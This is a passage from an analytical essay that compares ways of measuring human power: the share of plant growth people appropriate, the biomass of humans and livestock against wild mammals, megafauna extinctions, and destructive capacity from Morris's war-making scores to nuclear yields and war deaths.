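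The evidence for any particular limit is thin. Richardson said that removing so much energy from nature "must be a driver of biodiversity loss", which is plausible, but Haberl and colleagues report only indirect support. A few studies found more species where more plant growth remains, but nobody has been able to test the link directly because there are no detailed maps of how many species each place has lost. Stenzel and colleagues say that a threshold for the whole planet needs further research.

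### A share has a ceiling

Unlike economic output, HANPP has a ceiling. It can exceed 100 per cent of potential growth only for a few years, where people run down a stock of timber. From 13 per cent in 1910, the share could grow less than eightfold, and from 25 per cent it can only quadruple.

Some economists overlooked this difference. After Vitousek's highest estimate appeared, they argued that the economy could not grow many times larger if people already took about 40 per cent of plant growth on land. The argument lost support as evidence accumulated that output could rise much faster than HANPP. Between 1910 and 2005, HANPP per dollar of world output, at 1990 prices, fell from 2.5 kilograms to 0.3 kilograms.

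The ceiling matters less for growth since the start of the Holocene, because the share was so small then. Plant matter holds about 40 gigajoules of energy per tonne of carbon. If the 5 million foragers of 10,000 BCE each got all of their 5,000 kcal a day from plants, they used about a million tonnes of carbon a year, or 0.002 per cent of potential growth. The rise to 25 per cent would then be roughly 14,000-fold. But HANPP also includes plant matter burned in fires that people start, and many foragers burned grassland and forest. If their fires consumed just 0.1 per cent of each year's growth, the rise would be less than 250-fold. Nobody knows how much they burned, so HANPP cannot provide a reliable growth factor for the whole Holocene.

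### Power without plants

Britain is a hard case for HANPP as a measure of human power. Between 1800 and 2000 it industrialised, acquired the largest empire in history and lost it, yet above-ground HANPP in the United Kingdom stayed between 60 and 70 per cent of potential plant growth, with no clear trend. In Austria, HANPP fell from about 60 per cent in 1830 to about 50 per cent in 1995, while the population doubled.

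Trade explains part of this. Britain imported much of its food, and that food counts towards HANPP in the countries that grew it. The larger reason is fossil fuel, which supplied heat and motion without taking up fields or forests. The 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon that people appropriated in 2005 held about 590 exajoules of energy. World energy supply in 2025 was similar, at about 600 exajoules, and most of it came from fossil fuels, which HANPP does not count.

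Doughty addresses this gap by calling a country "ecologically bankrupt" if its people and wild animals use more energy, including fossil fuels, than all its plants could produce. In the 2015 version, 82 countries with 5.4 billion people were bankrupt and 52 countries with 1.2 billion were not. The world as a whole would probably not be bankrupt, since human appropriation and world energy supply together equal only about half of the energy in potential plant growth. The bankrupt countries are the more crowded ones, and they can use more energy than their plants could produce by burning coal and oil.

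Replacing fossil fuels with plants would raise HANPP. Krausmann and colleagues projected that HANPP would reach 27 to 29 per cent in 2050 if past trends continued, but 44 per cent if people also took another 250 exajoules a year from energy crops and wood. A society that made this switch would have a far higher HANPP, even though it might be able to do exactly what it did before. *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change* (Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that future pressure from land use depends heavily on farm productivity and the demand for energy crops.

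### Ruined pasture and watered desert

HANPP can also rise when nobody gains anything. If a pasture would naturally grow 3 tonnes of carbon a year and cattle eat 0.6 tonnes of it, HANPP is 20 per cent. If overgrazing then ruins the soil and growth falls to 1.8 tonnes while the cattle still eat 0.6, HANPP is the 1.2 tonnes of lost growth plus the 0.6 tonnes eaten. That is 1.8 tonnes, or 60 per cent, three times the earlier figure, although the herder gets no more meat or milk.

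Losses on this scale are realistic. Haberl and colleagues cite a study in which degraded farmland in dry regions had typically lost 20 to 40 per cent of its potential growth. Worldwide, the degradation of dry land reduces annual plant growth by about 2 per cent, or roughly a twelfth of all HANPP. On the affected land, the loss is about as large as everything people harvest there.

HANPP clearly fails as a measure of capacity here. It is a better measure of control over other species, because wild grazers lose their food whether or not the herder benefits. But control means being able to decide what happens, and a herder who ruins a pasture by accident did not choose that outcome.

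Irrigation produces the opposite error. Suppose a patch of desert naturally grows 1 tonne of carbon a year. Farmers irrigate it, grow 6 tonnes, harvest 4.5 and leave 1.5. HANPP is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 tonnes, even though turning desert into wheat fields is one of the greatest displays of human power over a landscape. In a narrow sense the negative value is right, because more plant growth is left after the harvest than the desert produced, but the desert's original animals may not be able to use wheat stubble.

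### Who eats the rest

HANPP is clearly better than total energy use at avoiding one kind of false positive. A billion cattle use a lot of energy without having much power, and HANPP attributes the grass they eat to the people who keep them. But consuming a large share of plant growth is not itself a sign of power. Fungi and bacteria consume far more plant matter than people do, mostly dead leaves, wood and roots, without deciding what happens to other organisms. The human share matters because people can choose, at least to some extent, which land to clear and which to leave alone.

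HANPP also does not measure what happens to the growth that people leave behind. About three-quarters of potential growth remains for other species, but a tonne of it counts the same whether elephants or termites eat it. The extinction of the large plant-eaters changed which animals ate billions of tonnes of plants without directly changing HANPP.

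## The weight of humans and livestock against wild mammals

Comparing the biomass of mammals shows which animals people have displaced, which HANPP does not. Biomass is the total mass of a group of organisms, given either as live weight or as the carbon they contain, which is about a sixth of live weight. A count of individuals would be less useful because a bat would count as much as an elephant. By live weight, humans make up 36 per cent of the world's mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 per cent and wild mammals 5 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

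### How to weigh the world's mammals

The total mass of a group of animals is their number times their average mass. In 2021 there were 7.95 billion humans, with an average mass of 50 kilograms including children, for a total of 398 million tonnes. For livestock, researchers multiply United Nations counts of each kind of animal by typical weights in each region.

The mass of wild mammals is much harder to estimate. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) collected estimates of the total population of several hundred species. These species make up only about 6 per cent of land mammal species but most of the mass, and the rest was estimated with a statistical model. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where most of the team works, gives the result as about 20 million tonnes on land and 40 million at sea, compared with 630 million tonnes of livestock.

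Santini and two colleagues argued that total population reports are ill-suited to estimating the total mass of wild mammals. They instead multiplied locally measured densities by the size of each species' range, and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues showed in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that about 85 per cent of this mass came from ten closely monitored species. The method implied that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1. Researchers tend to study animals in places where the animals are common, so local densities usually overstate the average across the whole range.

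The reply is convincing about those ten species but less so about the overall error. Greenspoon and colleagues allow for a twofold error in each species' population and point out that relative errors shrink when they add many species together. That holds if the errors are random, but not if experts undercount most species. Even so, raising the estimate from 20 million tonnes to 55 million would increase the wild share of mammal biomass only from 5 to about 8 per cent.

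The livestock figure may deserve more suspicion than it gets. *Circling the drain* estimates that domesticated animals made up 76 per cent of the 1,850 million tonnes of vertebrates in 2015. That is about 1,400 million tonnes, more than twice the Weizmann figure, and the total mass of poultry is far too small to explain the gap.

### From half to 95 per cent

Lior Greenspoon's team then extended its census back to 1850. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. The weight of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while that of humans and domesticated mammals has risen to about 1,100 million tonnes.

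The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) estimates that the total mass of wild mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since 1850, from 200 to 60 million tonnes, which is a more than threefold decline. The 60 million tonnes matches the 2023 census. The 1850 total is much less certain, and the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Ecology* (2025), advises caution about all 19th-century figures, so it is safer to say that the total has fallen by more than half.

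Marine mammals account for about three-quarters of the decline in wild mammal biomass. They fell from about 130 to 40 million tonnes, mainly because of industrial hunting in the mid-20th century, while wild land mammals fell from about 50 to 20 million. Farming therefore had little to do with most of the decline. Estimates of whale numbers before whaling rely on catch records, models and expert opinion. A separate reconstruction, *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales*, assumes for lack of historical information that the numbers of 47 marine species never changed, which probably understates the loss.

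The biomass of humans and their animals changed more than that of wild mammals. If wild mammals still weighed 200 million tonnes, humans and their animals would make up 85 per cent of mammal biomass instead of 95. Since 1850, human biomass has grown about eightfold and the number of people six- or sevenfold, so the average person must be heavier, presumably because children make up less of the population and adults are taller and fatter.

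### Back to the Ice Age

Nobody can count extinct animals, so estimates for earlier dates depend on general rules. Barnosky, in *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions*, published the most widely used ones in 2008. He relied on the rule that larger animals live at lower densities, and assumed that each species occupied 7 to 9 per cent of its continent. For a plant-eater weighing 1,000 kilograms, his formula gives:

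log₁₀(animals per km²) = 1.01 − 0.44 × log₁₀(1,000) = −0.31

That is about one animal for every two square kilometres. A range of 2 million square kilometres, roughly 8 per cent of North America, would hold about a million animals weighing a million tonnes in all. Barnosky added up such figures for every large species and presented the totals only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Other researchers think his totals are far too low. In *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023) estimate that plant-eating mammals together weighed about 700 million tonnes near the end of the last ice age. They assume 10 tonnes per square kilometre on 62 million square kilometres of open country, and 1 tonne on another 71 million of poorer land. An estimate based on methane trapped in ancient ice is similar, at 800 million tonnes.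 But many of the densities used to get the 10-tonne figure come from places known for large herds, such as the Serengeti, so they may be too high for the same reason as Santini's.

The table combines these estimates, in millions of tonnes. The human figure for 10,000 years ago comes from HYDE's population estimates.

| Date | Wild land mammals | Wild marine mammals | Humans and domesticated mammals |
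|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | no estimate | close to 0 |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | no estimate | under 1 |
| 1850 | 50 | 130 | 200 |
| Today | 20 | 40 | 1,100 |

If wild land mammals weighed 750 million tonnes in the ice age, their mass has since fallen by 97 per cent and the total mass of land mammals has grown by only half, so people mostly replaced wild animals with their own. If they weighed 120 million tonnes, their mass has fallen by 83 per cent and the total has grown about ninefold, so people mostly added to it. Our World in Data attributes that increase to fertiliser, better crops, cleared land and fossil fuels.

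Barnosky also concluded that, until about 12,000 years ago, the growth of human biomass largely matched the loss of other large mammals. This is hard to believe, because HYDE's estimate of 4.4 million people in 10,000 BCE, at 50 kilograms each, gives a total of 0.22 million tonnes, about a fifth of the biomass of the single species in the example above. If people caused the loss, they did so through their actions rather than by replacing the animals.

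### Why the large mammals died out

About half of all mammal species heavier than 44 kilograms went extinct in the last 50,000 years or so. The largest species had the highest rate of extinction. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to 1000 CE. The survivors include elephants, rhinoceroses and the hippopotamus. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial were among the extinct species.

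Svenning and colleagues think people were the main cause of the extinctions, partly because the dates differ so much between places. Most of the extinctions in Australia and New Guinea happened 60,000 to 40,000 years ago. Those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and New Zealand lost its giant birds only about 600 years ago. Where no earlier human species had lived, well-dated extinctions always came around or after the arrival of modern humans. Losses were also heaviest on the continents that people reached last. By Barnosky's count, Australia lost 88 per cent of its genera (groups of related species) of large mammals, South America 83 per cent, North America 72 per cent, Eurasia 35 per cent and Africa 21 per cent.

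Climate does not easily explain this pattern. Large mammals had survived earlier climate swings at least as severe as those of the last ice age. Climate change also gives no obvious reason why the largest animals died out while small mammals and plants mostly did not. Hunting does explain this difference, since large animals generally breed slowly and cannot quickly replace their losses. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, found further support in the genomes of 139 living species, over 90 per cent of which had declined sharply in prehistory. The declines tracked the spread of modern humans rather than the climate. However, some of the same researchers wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

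The best evidence for climate as a cause of the extinctions comes from North America. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period to estimate how many people and animals were alive. It linked three extinctions to hunting and found five others consistent with climate change. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) reanalysed the same data with a different method and found that the animals' numbers correlated with climate but not with human numbers. Critics objected that no record from that period is accurate enough for such a test, but Stewart and colleagues defended their result.

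Even if that result is right, it does not rule out hunting, because a small number of newcomers could drive a slow-breeding species into decline without a matching rise in their own population. A cold spell in North America also cannot explain why Australia lost its giant animals tens of thousands of years earlier. People therefore seem most likely to be the main cause worldwide, with climate contributing in some regions, but the matter is not settled. *Expanding the Zooarchaeology by Mass Spectrometry reference library for North American mammals* describes the causes in North America as still "fiercely debated", and *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the South American evidence inconclusive.

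### Hunters without farms or states

Many of these extinctions happened before anyone farmed, and nearly all of them before the first states, when only a few million people were alive. If those people did wipe out most of the largest land animals, humans already had great power of one kind over other species when the other measures had barely begun to rise. Any growth factor that starts in 10,000 BCE leaves out this earlier power.

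Early hunters affected the surviving animals too. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* simulates how fires, foragers and large animals shaped European vegetation early in the Holocene. To match the pollen record, the simulated people had to reduce the amount that large animals ate by 0 to 82 per cent if they also lit fires, and by 80 to 90 per cent if they did not. These figures come from fitting the model, not from measurements of hunting.

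But hunters who killed off a species may have had little control over the outcome, like the herder who ruins a pasture. No band could have known how many mammoths were left on a continent, and exterminating them meant losing a source of food. Later societies can choose more deliberately. Governments banned the commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago, although whale populations have only partly recovered. Since the 1960s, Europe's bison and beavers have each increased more than 160-fold and its wolves more than 18-fold, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance.

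These recoveries show a problem with using biomass to measure power. When people let wolves and bison return, the human share of mammal biomass falls, even though people have kept their control and only used it differently.

### Mass in motion and the mass of things

In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025), Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues multiplied the biomass of humans and other animal groups by the distance each travels in a year. People weigh about 0.43 billion tonnes in total and travel about 30 kilometres a day on average, mostly in cars and on motorcycles. Human movement totals about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, more than 40 times the combined total for wild land mammals, birds, insects and other land arthropods. Human walking alone, at 600 billion tonne-kilometres, probably exceeds that combined total.

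Human biomass movement has grown about 40-fold since 1850. Human biomass grew eightfold, so the average distance travelled must have grown about fivefold. Most of that increase came from engines, so biomass movement reflects new abilities that body mass does not. It doesn't account for the purpose of travel, so an hour's commute counts for more than a short walk to work.

In the ocean, greater movement has not meant greater power. Fish move about 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, more than seven times as much as people, yet fishing and whaling have cut movement there by about 60 per cent since 1850. This casts doubt on the claim by Ron Milo, whose laboratory produced the estimates, that the metric reveals "the true balance of power on Earth".

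In 2020 the mass of human-made objects passed the mass of all living things, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. This is better evidence of capacity than body mass, since the objects include roads, machines and houses. But it is a stock, so it counts an empty office block in full. It also counts a wooden bridge for much less than a concrete one that does the same job.

### Cattle, chickens and ants

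Cattle are the clearest case in which biomass overstates a species' power, and total energy use overstates theirs too. They make up 38 per cent of the world's mammal biomass, slightly more than humans do, but people decide when they breed and die. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct.

Chickens and other poultry similarly make up about 71 per cent of bird biomass. That figure is uncertain because estimates for wild birds vary so much. Two methods gave 5 and 24 million tonnes, and the usual figure of about 11 million is their geometric mean. Rosenberg and colleagues use only 3 million. Poultry outweigh wild birds on all of these estimates, but this does not give chickens any power.

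Wild animals can be false positives too. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate that land arthropods have a live weight of about 1 billion tonnes, close to that of humans and livestock together. The world's roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person, weigh about a fifth as much as humanity. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, warn against judging ants' ecological importance by their weight, partly because their numbers may matter more. Bacteria and similar microbes weigh about 200 billion tonnes, some 180 times as much as humans and livestock.

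Ants and bacteria have enormous effects on soils, food webs and the health of other species, but unlike people they cannot choose those effects, and mass does not measure this difference.

### Should livestock count as human power?

The case for counting livestock is that they exist in such numbers because people want them to. Cattle turn grass that people cannot eat into meat, milk and, in many places, work. They also occupy land where wild grazers could live. Leaving livestock out would hide much of how people have affected other mammals.

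Leaving out livestock would also shift the date at which the human side drew level with wild mammals to after 1850. Humans alone weighed roughly 54 million tonnes in 1850, about a fifth of the combined weight of humans and wild mammals, and they make up about 88 per cent of it today. With livestock included, the human share was already half in 1850 and is 95 per cent today.

The argument against using livestock mass to measure human power is that a tonne of cattle does not give people any fixed amount of power. If everyone replaced beef with beans, most of the world's cattle would disappear, and people could still do nearly everything they do now and would have a lot of land to spare. When tractors replaced horses and oxen, farmers gained capacity while the mass of their working animals fell. Energy capture already includes livestock feed, so adding the animals to a measure of capacity would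 count some of that energy twice.

Whether livestock should count towards human power depends on the kind of power. They should count as capacity only for the food and work they provide. They are good evidence of control over others, because few relations between species are as one-sided as the one between a farmer and a cow. That evidence comes from people's control of the animals rather than the animals' weight, since breeding heavier cows gives a farmer no more control over them.

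### A share of which living things?

The figure of 95 per cent also depends on comparing humans only with mammals. All life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion and animals about 2 billion, according to *The Woody Planet*. These totals go back to a 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, the forerunner of Greenspoon's. Humans and their domesticated mammals contain about 0.18 billion tonnes of carbon, so their share looks very different as the comparison widens:

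| Compared with | Share of humans and domesticated mammals |
|---|---|
| Land mammals | 98% |
| All mammals | 95% |
| All animals | about 9% |
| All living things | about 0.03% |

Wild mammals are a reasonable group to compare with humans and livestock because they are humans' closest relatives, many of them need the same land, and the large ones were the animals most likely to compete with people or eat them. A 95 per cent share for humans and livestock is good evidence that people have displaced wild mammals, but it does not show that people have similar power over other life, such as insects or microbes.

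A species with a tiny share of biomass can still be powerful. Plants contain about 6,000 times as much carbon as humans do, but *Circling the drain* estimates that people have cut the biomass of land vegetation by roughly half since farming began.

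## Destructive capacity

Destructive capacity is the harm people could do, whereas biomass and plant growth measure effects they have already had. It bears more directly on control over others than energy does, because one side in a conflict of interests can kill the other or threaten to.

A society's destructive capacity depends on the force of each weapon, but also on having people to use its weapons and a way of getting both to the battlefield. The deaths in a war show how much of this capacity people used, which may be very little. Destructive capacity is also different from the ability to win. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States had far more powerful weapons, far stronger armed forces and far fewer dead, but its side lost.

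### Morris's scores for war-making

Morris defines war-making capacity as the destructive power available to a society. He means the number of fighters it can field, adjusted for the range and force of their weapons, how fast it can deploy them, its defences and its supply lines. He also wants the score to reflect morale, leadership and how quickly an army learns. Unlike his score for information technology, this one has no formula. He gives the United States 250 points for the year 2000, then works backward through the military histories, judging how many times weaker each earlier society was.

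Morris puts nuclear weapons on the same scale as other weapons. He argues that they are far more destructive but not incomparably so, since people measure the force of both nuclear and ordinary bombs in tons of TNT. Russia had about twice as many nuclear warheads as the United States in 2000, but he judges that American advantages in ships, aircraft, training and supply easily outweighed this.

The table gives his scores for selected dates.

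| Date | West | East | West divided by East |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 1 CE | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| 1200 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1500 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 1700 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| 1800 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| 1900 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2000 | 250 | 12.5 | 20 |

By these figures, Western capacity grew 12-fold in the three thousand years before 1 CE, about fourfold in the next 1,800 years, tenfold in the 19th century and 50-fold in the 20th. The total rise is 25,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the 19th and 20th centuries account for about three-fifths of it.

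The Western score also fell by two-thirds between 100 and 600 CE, though weapons hardly changed. Soldiers in 700 still fought with iron blades, metal armour, bows and horses, as the Romans had, but the Roman state that had paid and fed its soldiers had collapsed. Rome had about 250,000 men under arms in the 30s BCE, and medieval Western armies rarely reached a tenth the size of the imperial Roman forces. Morris thinks the West regained the Roman level only around 1500, when the Ottoman Turks had both large armies and guns.

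### A guess with a large effect

Morris acknowledges that the jump from 5 points to 250 in the 20th century is a guess. The comparisons behind it give very different ratios. In 2000, the largest army was only about twice the size of the largest in 1900, while the standard American rifle could fire roughly 30 times as many rounds a minute as its British counterpart of 1900. A common estimate is that artillery became 20 times more powerful. Aircraft have no ratio because no state used them in war until 1911.

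From this he settles on 50 to 1, but he considers 100 to 1 just as plausible. Elsewhere he refers to a "twentyfold increase" during the 20th century, which contradicts his table and is probably a slip. For the 19th century he guesses 10 to 1 but says the true ratio could easily be 20 to 1.

This has little effect on Morris's index, which gives the earlier scores almost no weight, but it greatly changes estimates of how much destructive capacity grew. Growth since 1800 is 500-fold on Morris's main estimates and 2,000-fold on his higher ones, but only 200-fold if the 20th century's increase was twentyfold.

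The starting score is no more certain. Morris chose 0.01 for 3000 BCE because it is a convenient round number and the smallest score the index can record. Any true value between 0.005 and 0.015 would round to it, so rounding alone means total growth could be anywhere from about 17,000-fold to 50,000-fold. All earlier societies score zero because Morris considers their destructive force too small to register, though he rejects the view that they were peaceful.

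### Lethality, prices and lists of weapons

Other researchers have tried to rely less on one person's judgement. In the 1960s the American military historian Trevor Dupuy built an index of how many people each weapon could in theory put out of action in an hour. He multiplied a weapon's rate of fire by the number of people each shot could hit and adjusted for range, accuracy and reliability. He assumed the targets stood packed together in the open. On this index a sword scores about 20, an 18th-century flintlock musket about 40 and a one-megaton nuclear bomb about 700 million.

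That is a rise of roughly 30 million times, compared with 25,000 times in Morris's scores. But soldiers spread out once they know what the other side's weapons can do. Dupuy estimated that an army of 100,000 men occupied about one square kilometre in ancient times, about 20 in Napoleon's time and nearly 3,000 in the Second World War. He found that the share of an army killed or wounded in a day of battle had generally fallen since the 17th century, even as weapons became far more lethal. His index is therefore a good measure of the force of weapons, but a poor guide to how dangerous battle was.

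The economic historian Philip Hoffman used prices to measure how efficiently weapons were made. If muskets become cheaper relative to the labour and materials that go into them, gunsmiths must have become more efficient. He found that guns in western Europe did become relatively cheaper over several centuries before the industrial revolution, and took this as evidence that Europeans were getting better at producing violence. Clerks recorded the prices at the time, and not to support any argument about the rise of the West. But a price series misses improvements in quality unless someone corrects for them, and it shows what a gun cost rather than how many a state could buy. The method also can't be applied to hydrogen bombs, because they have no market price.

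A third approach is to list which weapons a society had. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used the Seshat databank to record which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies had, across 35 regions and up to the industrial revolution. They grouped the technologies into metals, projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour, animals and fortifications, and combined these into one score per region per century. Citing critics, they call earlier attempts to score East and West "unduly subjective".

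In their data, the leading regions gained military technology at a fairly steady, almost linear pace after the fourth millennium BCE, and regions that started later caught up quickly. This is compatible with Morris's very different curve, because a list of technologies counts iron weapons once whether a society equips 5,000 men with them or 500,000. Such a list would therefore miss most of what the West lost after Rome. It also can't provide a growth factor for destructive power, since a society with 40 of the technologies is not twice as destructive as one with 20.

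Turchin and colleagues also tested what drove the change by predicting each region's score from its score a century earlier and other variables. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes and the spread of iron and cavalry predicted later gains, but state size and government sophistication did not once the other variables were taken into account. They acknowledge that an unmeasured cause could still explain the pattern, since the method only establishes the order in which changes occurred.

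If the result is right, it matters for control as well as for capacity. Effective weapons spread, partly because societies whose neighbours have them must copy them or lose. Humanity can then become steadily more capable of destruction while no society keeps its lead for long.

### Explosive yield

Explosive yield is the most objective of these measures, because it has a physical unit. It also covers only one kind of weapon.

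| | Equivalent in millions of tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb, 1945 | 0.015 |
| All bombs the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany, 1942–45 | 0.7 |
| One warhead for the Soviet SS-9 missile, 1966 | 25 |
| Largest bomb ever tested, Soviet Union, 1961 | 50–57 |
| All usable warheads in the world, early 2026 | about 2,000 |

The middle three figures are Morris's. The last one follows from Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), which puts the combined yield of the world's 9,745 usable warheads at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. At the usual estimate of 15,000 tons per Hiroshima bomb, that is about 2 billion tons, or nearly 3,000 times what the Eighth Air Force dropped in three years. The average warhead would yield about 200,000 tons, which seems reasonable because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists warheads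 of roughly 100,000 to 800,000 tons on Russia's long-range missiles.

All the usable warheads would release about 8.5 exajoules, the energy of two billion tons of TNT. The world uses about 600 exajoules a year, so the arsenal holds about five days' worth of ordinary energy use. The warheads are destructive because they would release this energy within a fraction of a second in places where people live.

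Yield overstates destruction. The distance at which a blast knocks down buildings grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A warhead with 14 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb destroys about six times the area. The world's usable warheads are equivalent to 135,000 Hiroshima bombs by yield, but to at most about 56,000 by area. Deaths are even less proportional to yield. The Hiroshima bomb killed 140,000 people in 1945, and multiplying that by 135,000 gives 19 billion, more than twice the number of people alive.

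The number of nuclear warheads peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Monitor sees ‘concerning’ rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate 12,187 for January 2026, a drop of more than four-fifths. They estimate that 4,012 of these were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and that 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use has risen every year since 2017, when it was 9,272.

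The world has given up most of its nuclear warheads since the 1980s, but the drop in warheads overstates the loss of destructive capacity. The states that gave up warheads can still make them, and the remaining warheads could still destroy every large city in the world. Individual warheads have also become smaller, partly because they have become more accurate. Kristensen and Korda give the example of a new American bomb whose guided tail lets it do the same job with a lower yield. Because a lower yield can mean a more effective weapon, the later part of any curve based on megatons is hard to interpret.

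### Capacity and use

War deaths have not risen in line with Morris's scores. If they had, the wars of the 20th century would have killed several times the world's population.

Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, compared the populations and armed forces of 295 societies, from small groups of foragers and farmers to modern states. They also compared the number of fighters with the number of deaths in 430 conflicts. Their best-fitting equations are:

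fighters = 0.10 × population^0.86

deaths = 0.04 × fighters^1.18

An exponent below 1 means that the number of fighters grows more slowly than the population. A society of 1 million people would field about 14,500 fighters (1.4 per cent of the population), and a society of 10 million would field about 105,000 (1.0 per cent). The exponent in the other equation is above 1, so deaths grow faster than the number of fighters. The smaller society would lose about 3,200 people and the larger one about 33,600. Both losses are roughly 0.3 per cent of the population because the two effects nearly cancel.

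This is only an illustration, since the two equations come from different data. For countries in the two world wars, the researchers estimated directly how deaths rose with population and got an exponent of 0.82. A country with ten times as many people had about 6.6 times as many deaths, so larger countries tended to lose a smaller share of their population.

Oka and colleagues think deaths per fighter rose because large societies depend on food supplies and public health services that war destroys. They consider this a more likely reason than better weapons. In their data, the war over Biafra in Nigeria involved about 150,000 fighters and killed around a million people, but only 50,000 to 75,000 of the dead were fighters. Hunger and disease killed most of the others.

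One study found no significant difference between small societies and modern states at war, after allowing for their size, in either the share of people who fight or how deadly the fighting is. It could easily have missed a real difference, because it covered only 18 small societies and 21 conflicts among them, and results within that group varied a lot. Still, if deaths had risen in proportion to destructive capacity, the difference should have been visible even in a sample this small.

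The worst events in history fit the same pattern. By rough estimates, the Black Death and the conquests that Genghis Khan began each killed about a tenth of the people alive, while the First World War and the influenza pandemic that followed it together killed about 4 per cent. The Black Death is not evidence about human weapons, but the Mongols killed on horseback with bows and blades, helped by famine. Morris puts the strongest steppe societies at about 0.1 points, and the Mongols under Genghis Khan apparently at 0.13. (The text prints 1.3, but describes it as roughly twice the 0.06 or 0.07 of earlier nomads.) He gives the West of 1900 nearly 40 times the Mongols' score.

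The comparison somewhat understates the destructive capacity of 20th-century armies, because the Mongol conquests went on for decades, while the First World War lasted four years. Modern armies can kill much faster. But over the long run, the share of humanity that people kill has depended more on how long they fought, whom they attacked and whether the survivors could eat than on the power of their weapons.

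Peace since 1945 does not prove that peace will continue. A nuclear war could kill a larger share of humanity than any earlier war, and the record of past deaths contains no information about such a war because only one side in one war has ever used nuclear weapons. For rare events, we need to measure both destructive capacity, which shows how bad things could get, and past use, which shows how bad they have usually been.

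### East and West

A measure of destructive capacity should predict who prevails in a conflict. China and the West are a hard case for Morris's scores, which put the West ahead by about 4 to 1 in 1800, 5 to 1 in 1900 and 20 to 1 in 2000. In the 19th century, Western states forced China to open its ports, hand over Hong Kong and pay large indemnities. In 2000 they could not have forced such concessions, even though their lead was several times larger.

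The coercion had not begun in 1800. Only a few years earlier, China had sent away a British embassy that came to ask for better terms of trade, and the first war was in 1839–42. A British officer who saw Chinese forces during it thought they looked like the illustrations in a 14th-century chronicle. Taken literally, his comparison would give China about 0.11 points, though Morris suspects some exaggeration. If the Western score rose from 0.5 to 5 over the century at a constant percentage rate, it had reached about 1.3 by 1840, so the ratio of the Western score to China's was probably more like 11 to 1.

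The Eastern score for 1900 is Japan's, not China's. Japan was a partner of the Western powers rather than their victim. Its troops played the main part in the foreign expedition that relieved Beijing's diplomatic quarter that year, and Britain made it an ally in 1902. Japan had decisively defeated China in 1894–95, so China's score must have been lower than Japan's, and the West's lead over China must have been greater than 5 to 1.

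These corrections reduce the contrast, but it remains if the score for 2000 is right. Morris has good evidence for a large gap in that year. The United States outspent China by more than 20 to 1, or by 9 to 1 after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. It had more than 25 times as many nuclear warheads and 11 aircraft carrier groups, while China had none. Yet analysts regularly doubted that American forces would dare to take on China's submarines and missiles around Taiwan.

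The wargame designer James Dunnigan reached a very different result. He gave the United States 2,488 points on land and 302 at sea, and China 827 and 16. The American lead is between about 3 to 1 and 5 to 1, depending on how one combines the land and sea scores. If Dunnigan is right, the West's lead over China was smaller in 2000 than in 1840, and much of the puzzle disappears.

Dunnigan did not explain how he arrived at his scores. Morris thinks they give too much weight to the size of forces and too little to technology, and cites the one-sided battles against Iraq's army in 1991 and 2003. But he accepts that the same technology did much less to help the United States occupy and pacify the countries it had defeated. A ratio of 20 to 1 may be about right for a battle in open desert but much too high for controlling a city afterwards.

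### Why destruction is not control

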